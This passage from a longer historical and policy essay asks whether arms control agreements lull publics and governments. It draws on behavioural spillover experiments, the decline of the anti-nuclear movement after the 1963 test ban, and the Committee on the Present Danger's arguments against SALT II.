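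People's actual behaviour sometimes follows the same pattern. Tiefenbeck, Staake and colleagues (2013), in *For better or for worse?*, gave households weekly feedback on their water use. The households then used about 6 percent less water but nearly 6 percent more electricity.

Voluntary promises by companies are probably a closer comparison for arms control, because the companies that make them are also the ones a stronger rule would restrict. Malhotra, Monin and Tomz (2018), in *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?*, ran experiments with voters, environmental activists and government officials. Learning about companies' modest voluntary environmental programmes made people in all three groups less likely to seek stricter government rules. The effect was strongest when every company in the industry had joined. By analogy, a joint statement by two rivals might reduce demand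 for stronger measures more than a promise by one of them would.

The results for activists and officials matter most here because these people followed environmental policy closely or made decisions about it, and so might be expected to be harder to satisfy than ordinary voters. But a voluntary programme can also draw attention to a problem and make regulation seem more normal. Other experiments suggest that a company's announcement of new practices can increase support for a law requiring them, depending on people's politics.

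### Studies that found little or no effect

The most direct recent challenge is *Exposure to individual climate solutions does not reduce support for systemic solutions* (Ghasemi, Almasi and colleagues, 2025). It built on a series of 2023 experiments in which people who read about lifestyle changes later proposed fewer government policies. In the first experiment, 303 people in Iran and 308 Australian students each rated ten climate measures. Some saw eight lifestyle changes and two government policies, others saw the reverse, and a third group saw five of each. The second experiment used a stronger contrast, giving about 620 Australians eight lifestyle changes, eight government policies or, for comparison, a science quiz.

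Support for government policies stayed high whichever measures people saw. Participants saw little conflict between the two approaches and gave the government more of the responsibility. This is good evidence that reading about small measures does not always reduce support for larger ones. But Ghasemi and colleagues did not test what happens when people can adopt a cheap policy before deciding on an expensive one, as in the 2019 experiments, or when a government has announced that it has acted. Their result limits how far critics can generalize, but it does not overturn the carbon tax findings.

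Ghasemi and colleagues also list earlier studies that found no harm. In one, people who ate less red meat for environmental reasons were just as likely to donate to an environmental organization, and became more concerned about the climate. *Moderating spillover* (Sparkman, Attari and Weber, 2021) found that thinking about one's own green behaviour rarely reduced support for climate policy. One condition for a drop in support was that the costs seemed to fall on individuals rather than industry. Support could rise when people thought about how their actions reflected their values.

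Research on geoengineering, the deliberate intervention in the climate to limit warming, has also had mixed results. Many people worry that geoengineering will weaken efforts to cut emissions. They usually call this moral hazard, although it is closer to risk compensation when people feel less threatened by climate change.

Campbell-Arvai, Hart and colleagues (2017) gave 984 American adults information about ways of removing carbon dioxide from the air. Reading about some of these technologies made climate change seem less threatening, which lowered support for cutting emissions. Merk, Pönitzsch and Rehdanz (2016) found the opposite in Germany. They told some of more than 650 participants about a proposal to cool the planet by spraying particles into the upper atmosphere, then let all the participants spend money on carbon offsets. Those who had learned about the proposal bought more offsets,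 apparently because it alarmed them. A drastic remedy can therefore make a problem seem more serious, but the signing of an arms control agreement usually makes the problem seem less serious.

How people describe a measure also seems to matter. Raimi, Maki and colleagues (2019) found that reading about geoengineering reduced participants' support for cutting emissions more when it was described as a major solution than as a partial one. Raimi (2021), in *How to encourage pro-environmental behaviors without crowding out public support*, recommends presenting small actions as steps toward a larger goal. The preamble to the 1963 treaty does something similar, but the slow progress afterward suggests that promising further steps may do little if nobody is responsible for taking them.

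### From people to governments

These experiments are better evidence of how the public and legislators might react to a weak agreement than of how defence ministries might. A defence ministry employs people whose job is to look for threats and whose budgets depend partly on finding them. It also has secret information, as it did about the leaks from underground tests. But even an alert military could eventually lose funding if voters who felt safer elected a legislature that wanted to spend less.

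Governments can also plan for relaxation in advance, as Washington did with the safeguards of 1963. Drivers almost never make a comparable commitment, such as promising to slow down as a condition of buying better brakes.

Arms control also differs because a government's rival reacts to what the government does. In the earlier example, an agreement that removed 5 percent of the hazard was followed by a 20 percent cut in effort, and harm rose from 5 to 5.7. If the rival finds the cut reassuring and reduces its own threat by 15 percent, harm falls to about 4.8. If the rival takes advantage and increases the threat by 10 percent, harm rises to about 6.3. Military effort can make a country less safe by frightening its neighbour into arming, so reducing it is sometimes sensible. Hawks and their opponents disagree largely about which response to expect, and experiments on carbon taxes can't settle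 that.

Respondents in the 2019 experiments could also get the tax just by choosing it, whereas Kennedy needed Khrushchev, the Joint Chiefs and 67 senators to agree to a comprehensive test ban. The experiments support the second premise of the substitution charge, that a weak measure can reduce demand for a stronger one, but not the first, that the stronger measure was achievable.

Finally, most of these experiments lasted a few minutes and asked about imaginary decisions. A survey respondent who loses interest in a carbon tax after reading about an easier policy may change his mind the next day, or he may never think about the tax again. Taylor was worried about vigilance fading over years. To find out whether that happens, researchers have to look at what protesters, voters and governments did after agreements came into force.

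## The anti-nuclear movement after the test ban

In the early 1960s tens of thousands of Americans demonstrated against nuclear weapons, but by the middle of the decade few still did. Disarmament advocates who say the 1963 treaty lulled the public rely heavily on this decline in the movement's membership, money and activity. I. F. Stone, for instance, assumed in his case against the treaty that support for disarmament faded once the fallout stopped. But some of the decline began before the treaty and some well after it, and other things also changed in those years.

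### The groups and their best issue

*From Activism to Apathy* (Boyer, 1984) calls the National Committee for a Sane Nuclear Policy (SANE) by far the most important American anti-nuclear group. Veteran peace activists conceived it in 1957 and recruited the magazine editor Norman Cousins as one of its chairmen. SANE worked mainly through famous supporters, friendly politicians and newspaper advertisements. One advertisement showed the pediatrician Benjamin Spock frowning at a little girl above the words "Dr. Spock Is Worried." Thousands came to SANE's rally at Madison Square Garden in May 1960.

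Other groups preferred street protests. Women Strike for Peace began around Washington, D.C., in 1961 and soon had 50,000 women demonstrating in sixty cities. The Student Peace Union, founded in Chicago in 1959, drew hundreds of delegates to its national conventions. In February 1962 a coalition of campus groups brought 5,000 students to Washington, and a few of them met Kennedy's national security adviser.

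The British movement was larger for the size of the country. Its best-known event was an Easter march between London and the nuclear weapons laboratory at Aldermaston. The original proposal was for perhaps fifty or sixty marchers (The Spectator, 1963). *How Disarmament Activists Saved the World from Nuclear War* (Wittner, 2013) puts the peak at as many as 150,000. The Campaign for Nuclear Disarmament (CND) wanted Britain to give up its nuclear weapons whatever other countries did, and put most of its effort into winning over the Labour Party.

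Fallout was the movement's strongest issue because it was reaching people at home. Radioactive rain fell on Chicago in 1955, and by 1959 strontium-90 was appearing in wheat and milk. In 1957 the chemist Linus Pauling predicted that the tests already carried out would cause a million early deaths and leave 200,000 children with serious defects, according to an anniversary essay by Wittner in OpEdNews. Parents could worry about milk without having a view on Soviet intentions, and governments could stop adding to the danger just by stopping the tests. In late 1959, 77 percent of Americans wanted the testing moratorium to continue.

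Boyer adds that opposition to testing weakened when relations with Moscow worsened and grew when they improved. The campaign therefore did best when people were less worried about the Soviet Union.

### Measuring the decline

The Student Peace Union collapsed first. Only 25 delegates came to its convention in the spring of 1964, and it disbanded. Boyer seems to have taken the attendance figure from a 1983 letter to him, so it may be a recollection, but nobody disputes that the group disbanded.

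SANE survived by shifting its attention from nuclear weapons to the Vietnam War. According to records Boyer quotes, the agenda for a July 1966 board meeting combined disarmament, nuclear tests and the spread of nuclear weapons in a single item, ninth on a long list otherwise devoted to Vietnam and related matters. Cousins resigned in 1967 after a fight over how closely to work with the radical wing of the antiwar movement, and in 1969 SANE dropped the word "Nuclear" from its name. These records show how little attention SANE was paying to nuclear weapons, but Boyer gives no figures for its membership or income over time.

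The number of articles about nuclear weapons in American periodicals, which had risen sharply in 1954, also dropped steeply after 1963, though Boyer does not give the counts. The columnist Stewart Alsop complained in the late 1960s of "something like a conspiracy of silence".

International attendance at Easter marches rose after the treaty. Wittner's earlier essay, *The Nuclear Threat Ignored* (1998), estimates that 200,000 people marched in thirteen countries in 1962 and half a million in twenty countries in 1964, about eight months after the treaty was signed. Some of the growth came from the spread of marches to new countries, and the total does not show how many of the marchers were American. Still, the increase is evidence against the view that the treaty led protesters everywhere to stop marching.

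### Where Boyer's polls come from

Boyer's most striking evidence comes from two polls. He writes that 64 percent of Americans listed war, especially nuclear war, as the nation's most urgent problem in 1959, and only 16 percent did by 1965. The figures come from different publications and probably from different questions.

Boyer's footnote cites a volume of Gallup polls, which fits the 1965 figure, and a 1971 book, *Hopes and Fears of the American People*. Time described the book as a study drawing on data that Gallup's interviewers had collected. The 1959 figure may come from an international survey that the psychologist Hadley Cantril conducted around that year. According to the World Database of Happiness's *Study Cantril (1965)*, that survey included an open-ended question about people's worries and fears for their country's future. If this is the source, Boyer compared people's fears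 for the future with what they thought was the biggest problem at the time. Someone could easily answer the first question with nuclear war and the second with the cost of living.

Wording can greatly affect poll results. In a 1954 survey of 6,500 Americans, reported in The Harvard Crimson, only 8 percent were "worried most" about war and other world problems. That low figure is not evidence that fear of war rose eightfold by 1959.

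It is fairer to compare the 1965 figure with earlier answers to Gallup's question about the country's most important problem. *The Cuban Missile Crisis and U.S. Public Opinion* (Smith 2003) gives the results for November 1962, just after the crisis. About 24 percent named the threat of war, whether in general or with Russia, and another 31 percent said Cuba. Without the Cuba answers, the share naming war fell by about a third, to 16 percent in 1965, compared with a fall of three-quarters between Boyer's two figures. The true fall was probably larger than a third, since many people who said Cuba must have had war in mind.

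Public attention to the danger of nuclear war eventually collapsed. When Gallup asked people in 1969 to name the two or three most important problems, 63 percent mentioned Vietnam and only 2 percent mentioned nuclear war.

### Fear of war fell before the treaty

People can stop calling war the country's biggest problem without thinking it less likely, so polls about whether they expected war are a useful check. Mueller (1979), in *Public Expectations of War During the Cold War*, counted about 200 occasions since 1944 when pollsters asked Americans if they expected a world war. Pollsters almost stopped asking after 1963, so there is no good comparison of the years just before and after the treaty.

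| Date | Question | Share of Americans |
|---|---|---|
| August 1959 | Expect a world war within five years | 19% |
| September 1961 | Expect a world war within five years | 53% |
| April 1963 | Expect a world war within five years | 24% |
| Spring 1976 | Expect a world war within ten years | 43% |

Fear had fallen by more than half between the Berlin crisis of 1961 and April 1963, four months before the test ban was signed. In the same April poll, only 5 percent expected a world war within a year, the lowest figure Smith found for the 1950s and 1960s. The Cuban missile crisis seems to have contributed to the decline. Interviewers returned to 547 people in two Illinois communities during and just after the crisis, and 45 percent said that events in Cuba had made war with Russia less likely, while 28 percent said more likely.

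The 1976 figure is not comparable with the others, because people are more likely to expect a war within ten years than within five. Still, Cousins complained that year that hardly anyone talked about nuclear stockpiles any more, so a large minority evidently expected a world war and did nothing about it.

### Two historians' explanations

Boyer begins by setting aside two popular explanations. One is "psychic numbing", the psychiatrist Robert Jay Lifton's term for the way people deaden their feelings about a threat too terrible to face. The other is the influence of the Pentagon and its contractors. Both were present before 1963 as well as after, so Boyer thinks that neither can explain a sudden change. He offers five reasons of his own:

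- People thought the risk had fallen, partly because treaties gave an appearance of progress.
- The weapons lost their immediacy once tests had moved underground and there were no more mushroom clouds to film.
- Enthusiasm for nuclear power, the "peaceful atom", offset fear of the bomb.
- Nuclear strategy became a subject for experts, and the theory of deterrence suggested that the weapons would sit in their silos forever.
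- The Vietnam War and the New Left, the student radicals of the 1960s, drew activists elsewhere.

According to Wittner, the movement declined because some activists were exhausted after a decade of campaigning, many believed that the treaty and better relations with Moscow had ended the nuclear crisis, and others moved to the campaign against the Vietnam War. In his OpEdNews essay, he adds that public pressure to stop testing fell because fallout was no longer a major concern.

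Both historians treat the treaty as one of several causes. Neither tries to measure how much each cause contributed, but the dates rule out some explanations.

### Testing the rival causes

Relief after the missile crisis fits the timing of the movement's decline, but it cannot explain much of that decline by itself. Americans were even less worried about war in August 1959 than in April 1963, yet the movement was growing in 1959. The obvious difference is that newspapers in 1959 were full of reports about strontium-90, even though the superpowers had paused their tests. The crisis also helped the campaigners at first, giving efforts to ban testing "new impetus", as Wittner writes in *Norman Cousins and the Limited Test Ban Treaty of 1963*.

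Civil rights took over public attention in 1963, the year of the treaty. Gallup found that 52 percent of Americans considered race relations the country's biggest problem that year, according to The Washington Times (2014). With so many people giving that answer, fewer were left to name nuclear war, so mentions of it could fall even if nobody felt safer. Young activists were also drawn to the civil rights movement's sit-ins and marches, which looked more promising than SANE's advertisements. In 1963 and 1964 the main New Left group, Students for a Democratic Society (SDS), sent organizers into poor neighbourhoods, where they found that residents cared much more about garbage collection than about the arms race.

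Vietnam drew wide attention too late to explain why the public lost interest in nuclear weapons. In April 1964 only 36 percent of Americans told Gallup they had given any attention to developments there. Three months earlier Eugene Rabinowitch, who edited the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, had written that Americans were turning to other things. Some activists took up Vietnam sooner than the public did. A University of Wisconsin student group founded to oppose nuclear testing dropped the issue in the autumn of 1963 to organize a rally about Vietnam.

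The Vietnam War explains why the movement stayed quiet much better than the test ban does. In February 1965, 29 percent of Americans named Vietnam as a problem facing the nation and 26 percent named civil rights, according to PBS. By May 1966, 45 percent named Vietnam and 9 percent named civil rights, according to Gallup figures quoted by the Nixon Foundation. SANE's board gave the war as its reason for neglecting disarmament, recording that Vietnam "must receive the major emphasis until the war is ended". Critics of the treaty have no equally explicit SANE document that blames the test ban.

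SDS's 1963 manifesto, written soon after the treaty was announced, cited it as evidence that the Kennedy administration had "a deep desire to avoid general nuclear war". SDS concluded that it could trust officials to prevent a nuclear war and should concentrate on smaller wars and American power abroad. This is a lulling effect, because people who might have campaigned against the arms race cited the treaty as a reason to think the arms race was under control. SDS was leaning toward other causes anyway, for the reasons Boyer gives, so the treaty may only have confirmed a choice it was already making. Rabinowitch also named the treaty as a cause, along with the end of the Cuban confrontation and vague signs of friendlier relations.

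Protest movements often fade without any agreement. According to Meyer, who studies protest movements, a first wave of concern about nuclear weapons followed the bombing of Hiroshima and lasted just a few years, until fear of the Soviet Union overtook fear of nuclear war. That wave ended without a treaty, and the campaign of the early 1960s might also have run down by the end of the decade even without the test ban, although probably not as fast as the Student Peace Union did.

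### Did Britain follow the same path?

CND is a good comparison with SANE because the test ban gave it less of what it wanted. British campaigners worried about fallout too, but they also objected to the American bombers that patrolled over Britain with hydrogen bombs and to a treaty allowing American missile bases. The test ban did not change either. If the loss of the fallout issue was the main cause of decline, CND should have held up better than SANE.

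The British anti-nuclear movement seems to have declined after the test ban, although its troubles started earlier. The Labour Party conference voted for unilateral disarmament in 1960 and reversed the vote a year later. *Eight Years of CND*, a hostile 1966 article from the World Socialist Movement, says that many members were dismayed by the reversal and turned to direct action, then drifted away when that failed too. It reports that a heavily advertised national demonstration at Faslane in Scotland drew only 700 people in 1964. It would be unfair to compare this with the 150,000 at Aldermaston, since Faslane is a long way from London. But *Eight Years of CND* says the test ban had little to do with the decline, and the World Socialist Movement had no reason to protect the treaty's reputation.

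Boyer cites the researcher Nigel Young, who says the British groups faded in the mid-1960s, when protests against the Vietnam War overshadowed them. Britain had no troops fighting there, so a war can draw activists away from the nuclear issue even when their own government is not waging it. The British case therefore suggests that political defeat and competition from other causes explain the movement's decline better than the treaty does. It also suggests that American historians may give too much weight to events in Washington.

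### Satisfied or deceived?

The treaty ended the harm most people had complained about but left the weapons in place. The physicist Bernard Feld, quoted by Boyer, thought the treaty might have been an "ecological blessing" but called it "an arms-control disaster".

Some people may have left the anti-nuclear movement because the test ban gave them what they wanted, not because they were deceived. Suppose two women stop giving money to SANE in 1964. One joined because of the strontium-90 in her children's milk. She knows that testing continues underground, but she is content now that the milk is getting safer. The other wrongly believes that the superpowers have begun to disarm. Only the second has false assurance, and only she is likely to start giving again if she learns the truth. SANE loses the same amount of money either way, so we cannot tell from falling membership or income which kind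 of supporter left.

Anyone who followed the news in 1963 could find out what the treaty did not ban. CBS News' *The Test Ban Treaty* (1963), an hour-long evening broadcast three weeks before the Senate vote, stated plainly that the treaty still permitted underground explosions. A retired admiral said on the programme that there would be more of them. Senator Carl Curtis of Nebraska warned that the treaty would "promote a complacency". Supporters made fairly modest claims. Senator Hubert Humphrey said only that the treaty would inhibit the arms race without prohibiting it.

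Americans did not come to think the weapons less deadly, either. A few months after the missile crisis, 52 percent told Gallup that their chances of living through an all-out nuclear war would be poor. *Adult Beliefs, Feelings, and Actions Regarding Nuclear War* (Fiske 1986) reports that the share giving this answer rose from about 40 percent in the 1950s to about 70 percent in the 1980s. People apparently still believed that a nuclear war would kill them, but for a time they thought one less likely. Boyer himself says that the belief that war had become less likely was perhaps not "entirely illusory", because relations between the superpowers had improved even as their arsenals grew.

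Some people were still misled. The New York Times announced the agreement under a banner headline about a "Major Step toward Easing Tension", and Boyer writes that people welcomed it as the start of a process that would free the world of the nuclear menace. Those who expected that process to continue over the next decade were wrong. People were also deceived about fallout, because the governments kept silent about radioactive leaks from underground tests.

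Better information might have kept the supporters who mistakenly thought disarmament had begun. Those who had joined because fallout was contaminating milk were satisfied with the treaty, and SANE could have kept them only by interesting them in a problem it had not solved.

### The later revivals

Nuclear protest revived slightly while the treaty was still in force, which suggests that the treaty had not lulled the public for good. In 1967 Jerome Wiesner, formerly Kennedy's science adviser, was surprised by how little the public seemed to care about missile defence. Two years later opponents of a plan to build a missile defence system in North Dakota were holding rallies, and the Senate approved the plan only narrowly in August 1969. Boyer thinks the argument was mostly confined to specialists and a few columnists, and the 2 percent in Gallup's poll of that year supports him.

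Wittner dates the start of the next anti-nuclear movement to the late 1970s, when contamination from nuclear power plants revived old fears, the end of the Vietnam War freed peace groups to work on other causes, and US-Soviet relations worsened again. Nuclear power, which Boyer credits with calming people in the 1960s, now alarmed them. By 1980 American peace groups were uniting behind the Freeze, a proposal that both superpowers stop testing, building and deploying nuclear weapons. Nearly a million people rallied in New York in June 1982, and that autumn voters approved the Freeze in nine of the ten states where it was on the ballot. An estimated five million people demonstrated worldwide in the autumn of 1983. In a 1985 Gallup poll reported by the Los Angeles Times (1985), 23 percent of Americans named fear of war and international unrest as the country's most important problem.

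The mass movement of the 1980s arose while the test ban was in force and the superpowers were still testing underground, so such a movement did not need fallout from bomb tests. It was reacting to new missiles in Europe and to American administration officials who talked loosely about nuclear war. In 1959 the concern had been strontium-90 from fallout, and there was very little fear of war. Either kind of alarm seems to have been enough to produce a mass movement, and Americans felt little of either for most of the years between the treaty and the late 1970s.

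Even at the height of the Freeze, most of its supporters took no action. Fiske puts support for a mutual freeze at 77 percent, but finds that most people never wrote to a politician, signed a petition or gave money. Low activity is normal, so periods of high activity most need explaining.

A lull of about fifteen years could still have done a great deal of harm, because both superpowers put multiple warheads on their missiles during that time. A movement the size of the Freeze might have made that harder in 1970. It is unclear how much of the lull the treaty caused, since the Vietnam War would have occupied the same activists for most of those years even without a test ban.

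## The Committee on the Present Danger and the attack on détente

In the mid-1970s, American peace groups were still quiet about nuclear weapons, but hawks were organizing. In 1976 a group of former officials founded the Committee on the Present Danger (CPD), which argued that the Soviet Union was arming for dominance while détente kept Americans from responding. Its main target became SALT II, which Carter and Brezhnev signed in June 1979. The CPD's case combined two independent claims, one about what Soviet leaders wanted and one about how Americans react to treaties.

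### Nitze, Rostow and their allies

Paul Nitze and Eugene Rostow, both Democrats, were the central figures. Nitze had drafted NSC-68, the 1950 paper that set out the Truman administration's Cold War strategy and called for more military spending. He later became deputy secretary of defense and served on the SALT I delegation. Rostow, a Yale law professor, had been an under secretary of state. In April 1975 he was a spokesman for a task force of the Coalition for a Democratic Majority (1975) that urged liberal Democrats to support a larger defence effort.

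Vaisse (2002), in *Register of the Committee on the Present Danger records*, dates the committee's first planning meeting to March 1976 and its official founding to October 19. The founders waited until after the presidential election to announce it. Members joined by invitation, and most were public figures. The founders took the name from a committee of 1950–51 that had campaigned for a strong defence during the Korean War. The new committee supported neither party, and its founders distrusted the arms control policies of both Republican and Democratic presidents.

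Nitze had hoped for a high post under Carter. In July 1976 he joined other advisers at the home of Carter's mother in Plains, Georgia, where he disagreed with most of them about the Soviet threat. When Harold Brown, the new defence secretary, later suggested him for a senior Pentagon job, Carter refused and cited that meeting. *The Nitze Scenario*, a chapter of the biography *America's Cold Warrior*, attributes Nitze's attacks on Carter partly to spite. Spite may explain the bitterness of the attacks, but it doesn't explain their argument, because Nitze had published the core of it in *Foreign Affairs* in January 1976 and the planning group first met four months before the trip to Plains.

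### An agreement worse than none

The committee published its first statement, "Common Sense and the Common Danger", on November 11, 1976. It said the principal threat to the country was a Soviet "drive for dominance based upon an unparalleled military buildup". It warned that unless the United States responded, its alliances would weaken and it would face "bitter choices between war and acquiescence under pressure". Rostow (1978) quoted that passage to the Senate Budget Committee when he asked for more defence money than Carter had proposed.

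Together with Nitze's articles and speeches, these statements add up to the following argument:

1. Soviet leaders want military superiority and would use it to win concessions without a war.
2. SALT does not stop them, because it mainly limits the number of launchers and leaves them their largest missiles.
3. Americans believe that SALT has slowed the arms race, so Congress will not pay for the weapons the country needs.
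4. Without the treaty, Americans would see the danger and pay for those weapons.
5. The weapons would protect them better than the treaty's limits do.
6. Therefore the treaty is worse than no treaty.

Only the claims about what Americans believe and what Congress will fund are about lulling. Someone could believe that Moscow wanted superiority and still support SALT II if they expected the United States to keep modernizing its forces after signing. Carter took roughly this view. He expected the treaty to make Congress more willing to fund new strategic weapons, while Nitze expected it to make Congress less willing.

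Nitze and Paul Warnke, the official he most disliked, both thought that a treaty would reduce the American build-up. Warnke, whom Carter chose to run the arms control agency and negotiate SALT II, wanted each superpower to hold back in the expectation that the other would do the same. The Arms Control Association's *The Wohlstetter-Warnke Debate in Foreign Policy* describes this approach sympathetically. At Plains, Warnke predicted that without further agreements, political pressure at home and from allies would probably force the United States to build more weapons, although these "would not mean anything in military terms". Because he thought the extra weapons useless, he considered avoiding them an advantage of a treaty.

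In a paper he wrote for Carter in September 1976, Nitze recommended a treaty of unlimited duration that would leave neither side able to strike first. But in March 1977 he told Carter that Moscow would not agree to the necessary cuts under existing conditions, and that the United States had to strengthen its own forces first. He was therefore not claiming that SALT II was displacing a better treaty already within reach, because he thought a better treaty would have to follow a build-up.

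Nitze went on to help negotiate some of the Cold War's most ambitious arms control agreements, but the committee as a whole was harder to satisfy. Vaisse notes that it also doubted the wisdom of ratifying the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles. That treaty required both sides to destroy weapons under inspection, so shallow terms can't have been the committee's only objection to arms control.

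### The missile arithmetic

Nitze's technical case was about throw-weight, the total weight of warheads, decoys and guidance equipment a missile can send toward its targets. A missile with more throw-weight can carry more or larger warheads. A treaty that counts launchers can treat the biggest Soviet missile, the SS-18, as equal to the American Minuteman III. The SS-18 was about 33 metres long and weighed more than 200 tons at launch, while the Minuteman III was about 18 metres long.

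He feared a sequence that officials in the Carter administration came to call the Nitze scenario:

1. Soviet missiles destroy most American land-based missiles in their silos but avoid American cities.
2. The president still has submarines and bombers, which can destroy Soviet cities.
3. The Soviet government has already evacuated or sheltered the people in those cities, and has enough weapons left to destroy American ones.
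4. The president surrenders, because retaliating would cost a hundred million American lives.

Even Nitze thought an actual attack of this kind was very unlikely. He worried more that Soviet leaders who believed it could work might take risks in places such as the Middle East, confident that an American president would eventually back down, as Khrushchev had over Cuba in 1962.

In September 1979 Nitze sent Senator Frank Church his estimates of what a Soviet first strike would do:

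| Type of force | Share the United States would lose | Share the Soviet Union would use |
|---|---|---|
| Land-based missiles | About 90% | About 35% of warheads |
| Submarine-based missiles | 35% | Less than 20% |
| Bombers | 50% | None |

SALT II's limits roughly account for the 35 percent figure. By Nitze's count, the treaty let the Soviet Union keep 300 very large missiles and limited each SS-18 to ten warheads. That makes 3,000 warheads, or three for each of about 1,000 Minuteman missiles. The 300 missiles are about 37 percent of the 820 launchers the treaty allowed for land-based missiles with multiple warheads.

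The 90 percent figure depends on how well the Soviet warheads worked. If each had a 54 percent chance of destroying its silo, and the chances were independent, three warheads per silo would destroy about 90 percent of the silos. If each had a 40 percent chance, they would destroy 78 percent and leave about 220 missiles. The chances might not be independent, because an undetected flaw in the guidance system could make all three warheads miss. No country had ever launched hundreds of missiles at once, so Soviet planners could not be sure which figure was right.

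The same arithmetic explains why Nitze wrote to Carter in March 1977 that cutting launchers below the ceilings then under discussion (2,400 in all, and 1,320 for missiles with multiple warheads) would increase the danger of nuclear war unless the treaty also cut Soviet throw-weight. If the Soviet Union kept its largest missiles while both sides reduced their launchers, it would have the same 3,000 warheads to aim at fewer American silos. This objection is separate from the lulling argument, because an agreement with that flaw would be dangerous even if everyone understood it.

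As a remedy, Nitze proposed building many cheap shelters and moving a smaller number of missiles among them at random, so that an attacker would have to hit every shelter. *The Nitze Scenario* questions whether he understood how much this would cost.

### The replies from SALT II's defenders

Few of Nitze's better-informed critics denied that the missiles were becoming vulnerable. McGeorge Bundy, a former national security adviser, wrote to the White House in September 1978 that the problem was "unpleasantly real", but he called Nitze's scenarios "highly implausible". James Schlesinger, defence secretary from 1973 to 1975, had also worried about throw-weight and Minuteman, according to an official history from the U.S. Department of Defense. The main dispute was over what the Soviet Union could do with its advantage.

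Nitze himself estimated that 65 percent of the 656 American submarine-based missiles, or about 425, would survive a first strike, along with half the bombers. Schlesinger thought the Poseidon submarine missile was too weak and inaccurate to destroy Soviet silos, which supports part of the scenario. But a missile that can destroy a city can deter an attack even if it can't destroy a silo. The political scientist Robert Jervis argued in June 1980 that striking first could bring political gains only if the war stayed limited to military targets and the attacker's cities survived. He thought the fear of devastation made deterrence relatively easy.

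Nitze replied that Jervis was assuming Soviet leaders thought about nuclear war as Americans did. He regarded Soviet civil defence as evidence that they were preparing to survive one. The missile calculations alone could not settle the argument, because it also depended on whether Soviet leaders would accept enormous losses. Someone who thought they would not could accept every number in Nitze's table without finding the scenario alarming.

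The casualty estimates were even less certain than the missile estimates. At Plains, Nitze cited a calculation that by the mid-1980s American retaliation would kill only 4.5 percent of the Soviet population, or 11 or 12 million people. Brown and Cyrus Vance, later Carter's secretary of state, objected that this was a worst case and depended on questionable assumptions about civil defence and American targeting. A year later Nitze and Brown were arguing about wars that would kill 70 million people on one side and 100 million on the other. Nitze thought it mattered a great deal which side lost more. Brown doubted that anyone could distinguish between catastrophes on that scale, or estimate the deaths accurately enough to compare them.

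In June 1979 Vance also defended the treaty's limit of ten warheads on each SS-18, asking Nitze whether it was useful. Nitze thought it wasn't, because even without it the Soviet Union probably wouldn't load more than ten before the treaty expired at the end of 1985.

That is a reasonable objection, but the limit could have helped Nitze's own remedy. Suppose the United States hid 200 missiles among 4,000 shelters. With 3,000 warheads on its largest missiles, the Soviet Union could aim at three-quarters of the shelters, and on average 50 American missiles would escape attack. Without the limit, the Soviet Union could put 20 warheads on each of its largest missiles, for a total of 6,000, which would be enough to aim at every shelter with 2,000 left over. The shelters would therefore have worked better with a cap on warheads, but only if the cap lasted until they were built.

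### How the committee campaigned

The committee lost its first major fight when the Senate confirmed Warnke. Nitze had testified against the appointment in February 1977, telling senators that Soviet leaders did not respect weakness. In a later appearance he seemed to suggest that he was a "better American" than Warnke, which drew more attention than anything he said about missiles.

That April the committee published a pamphlet, "What Is the Soviet Union Up To?" According to Powerbase's *Political Warfare Timeline 1977*, Nitze praised Carter's position in the SALT negotiations at the launch. The previous month Carter had offered Moscow an ambitious package and a modest alternative, and Moscow had rejected both. The committee's relations with Carter soon worsened. After meeting Nitze, Rostow and others in August, Carter wrote in his diary that they had insinuated that the country was "on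 the verge of catastrophe".

During the SALT II debate, the Committee on the Present Danger (CPD) kept a record of each senator's position. Vaisse found drafts showing that the CPD was closely involved in preparing the Senate Armed Services Committee's report on the treaty. The CPD also briefed representatives of military associations in January 1979 and of women's organizations in March. Ronald Reagan, an inactive member, repeated its warnings in his radio talks.

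Nitze also had an authority that few opponents could match. He still held security clearances, and when he sent his estimates to senators, he added that two senior officers considered them consistent with classified studies. Members of Congress could not check the estimates because they could not see the American nuclear war plan, and Nitze had not seen the latest version either.

The committee also commissioned opinion polls and used the results in its publications and press conferences. Because it was campaigning against a treaty, it had an interest in how the questions were worded, so the polls are better evidence of how the committee worked than of what Americans thought.

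### Had Americans really been lulled?

In the spring of 1976, when the committee was getting started, 43 percent of Americans expected a world war within ten years. President Ford, facing Reagan's challenge, had dropped the word "détente", and Carter, his Democratic opponent, borrowed several of Reagan's attacks on Ford's foreign policy. Candidates in both parties expected to gain by attacking détente, which is hard to explain if it had made voters complacent.

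Later polls also show a good deal of distrust. *Arms Control With and Without Agreements* (1984), a paper from the director of the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, reports that about 70 percent of Americans thought the Soviet Union was cheating on existing agreements and would cheat on future ones. But the paper appeared eight years after the committee's founding, and Reagan had published a list of alleged Soviet violations in January 1984. The figure shows that a decade of arms control had not left people trusting Moscow, but it is weak evidence of how they felt in 1976.

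Distrust does not rule out lulling, either. A voter might assume that Moscow cheats and still think that a treaty makes war less likely. Another might expect a war but see no point in paying for another missile. To support the committee's argument, a poll would have to show that believing SALT was working made people less willing to pay for defence. A general question about détente, or about whether the Soviet Union keeps its word, can't show that.

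Rostow's complaint was partly about officials. He told senators in 1978 that "the government is in a strange mood", one that reminded him of British and American hesitation in the 1930s. Surveys of voters would not show whether people in Congress and the Pentagon had relaxed.

However, this version has a problem with dates. In Time's *The Detente Dilemma*, Kissinger called the charge that détente had sapped defence "standing history on its head". He wrote that Congress had tried to cut some $40 billion from military budgets during Nixon's first term, before anyone had heard of détente. Kissinger was defending his own policy, but the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency paper, which is very critical of SALT, supports him on the timing. According to the paper, real defence spending had been falling for seven years by the mid-1970s. That decline would have begun around 1968, before the SALT talks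 opened, so SALT could have prolonged it but not started it.

The committee could answer that Americans stayed wary in the late 1970s because people like Nitze kept warning them, and this is probably partly true. In 1979 senators demanded more military spending in return for considering SALT II, as Carter had hoped. Nitze had predicted the opposite, but the senators might have demanded less without his campaign. On this view, a treaty is most likely to lull people when it has no organized opposition, and SALT II had formidable opponents.

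Reagan's policy is harder for the committee to explain. The Senate never voted on SALT II, but Reagan observed its limits, to the committee's disappointment, while carrying out a large military build-up. The limits themselves evidently did not stop Americans from responding. The treaty could therefore have weakened the country's defences only through the reassurance that came with a signing and a Senate vote.

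### What Team B added

Nitze also had a chance to press his view inside the government about what the Soviets wanted. In 1976 George H. W. Bush, then director of the CIA, allowed a group of outsiders known as Team B to examine the same secret intelligence as the government's analysts. Richard Pipes, a Harvard historian, led the team, and Nitze was on its advisory panel.

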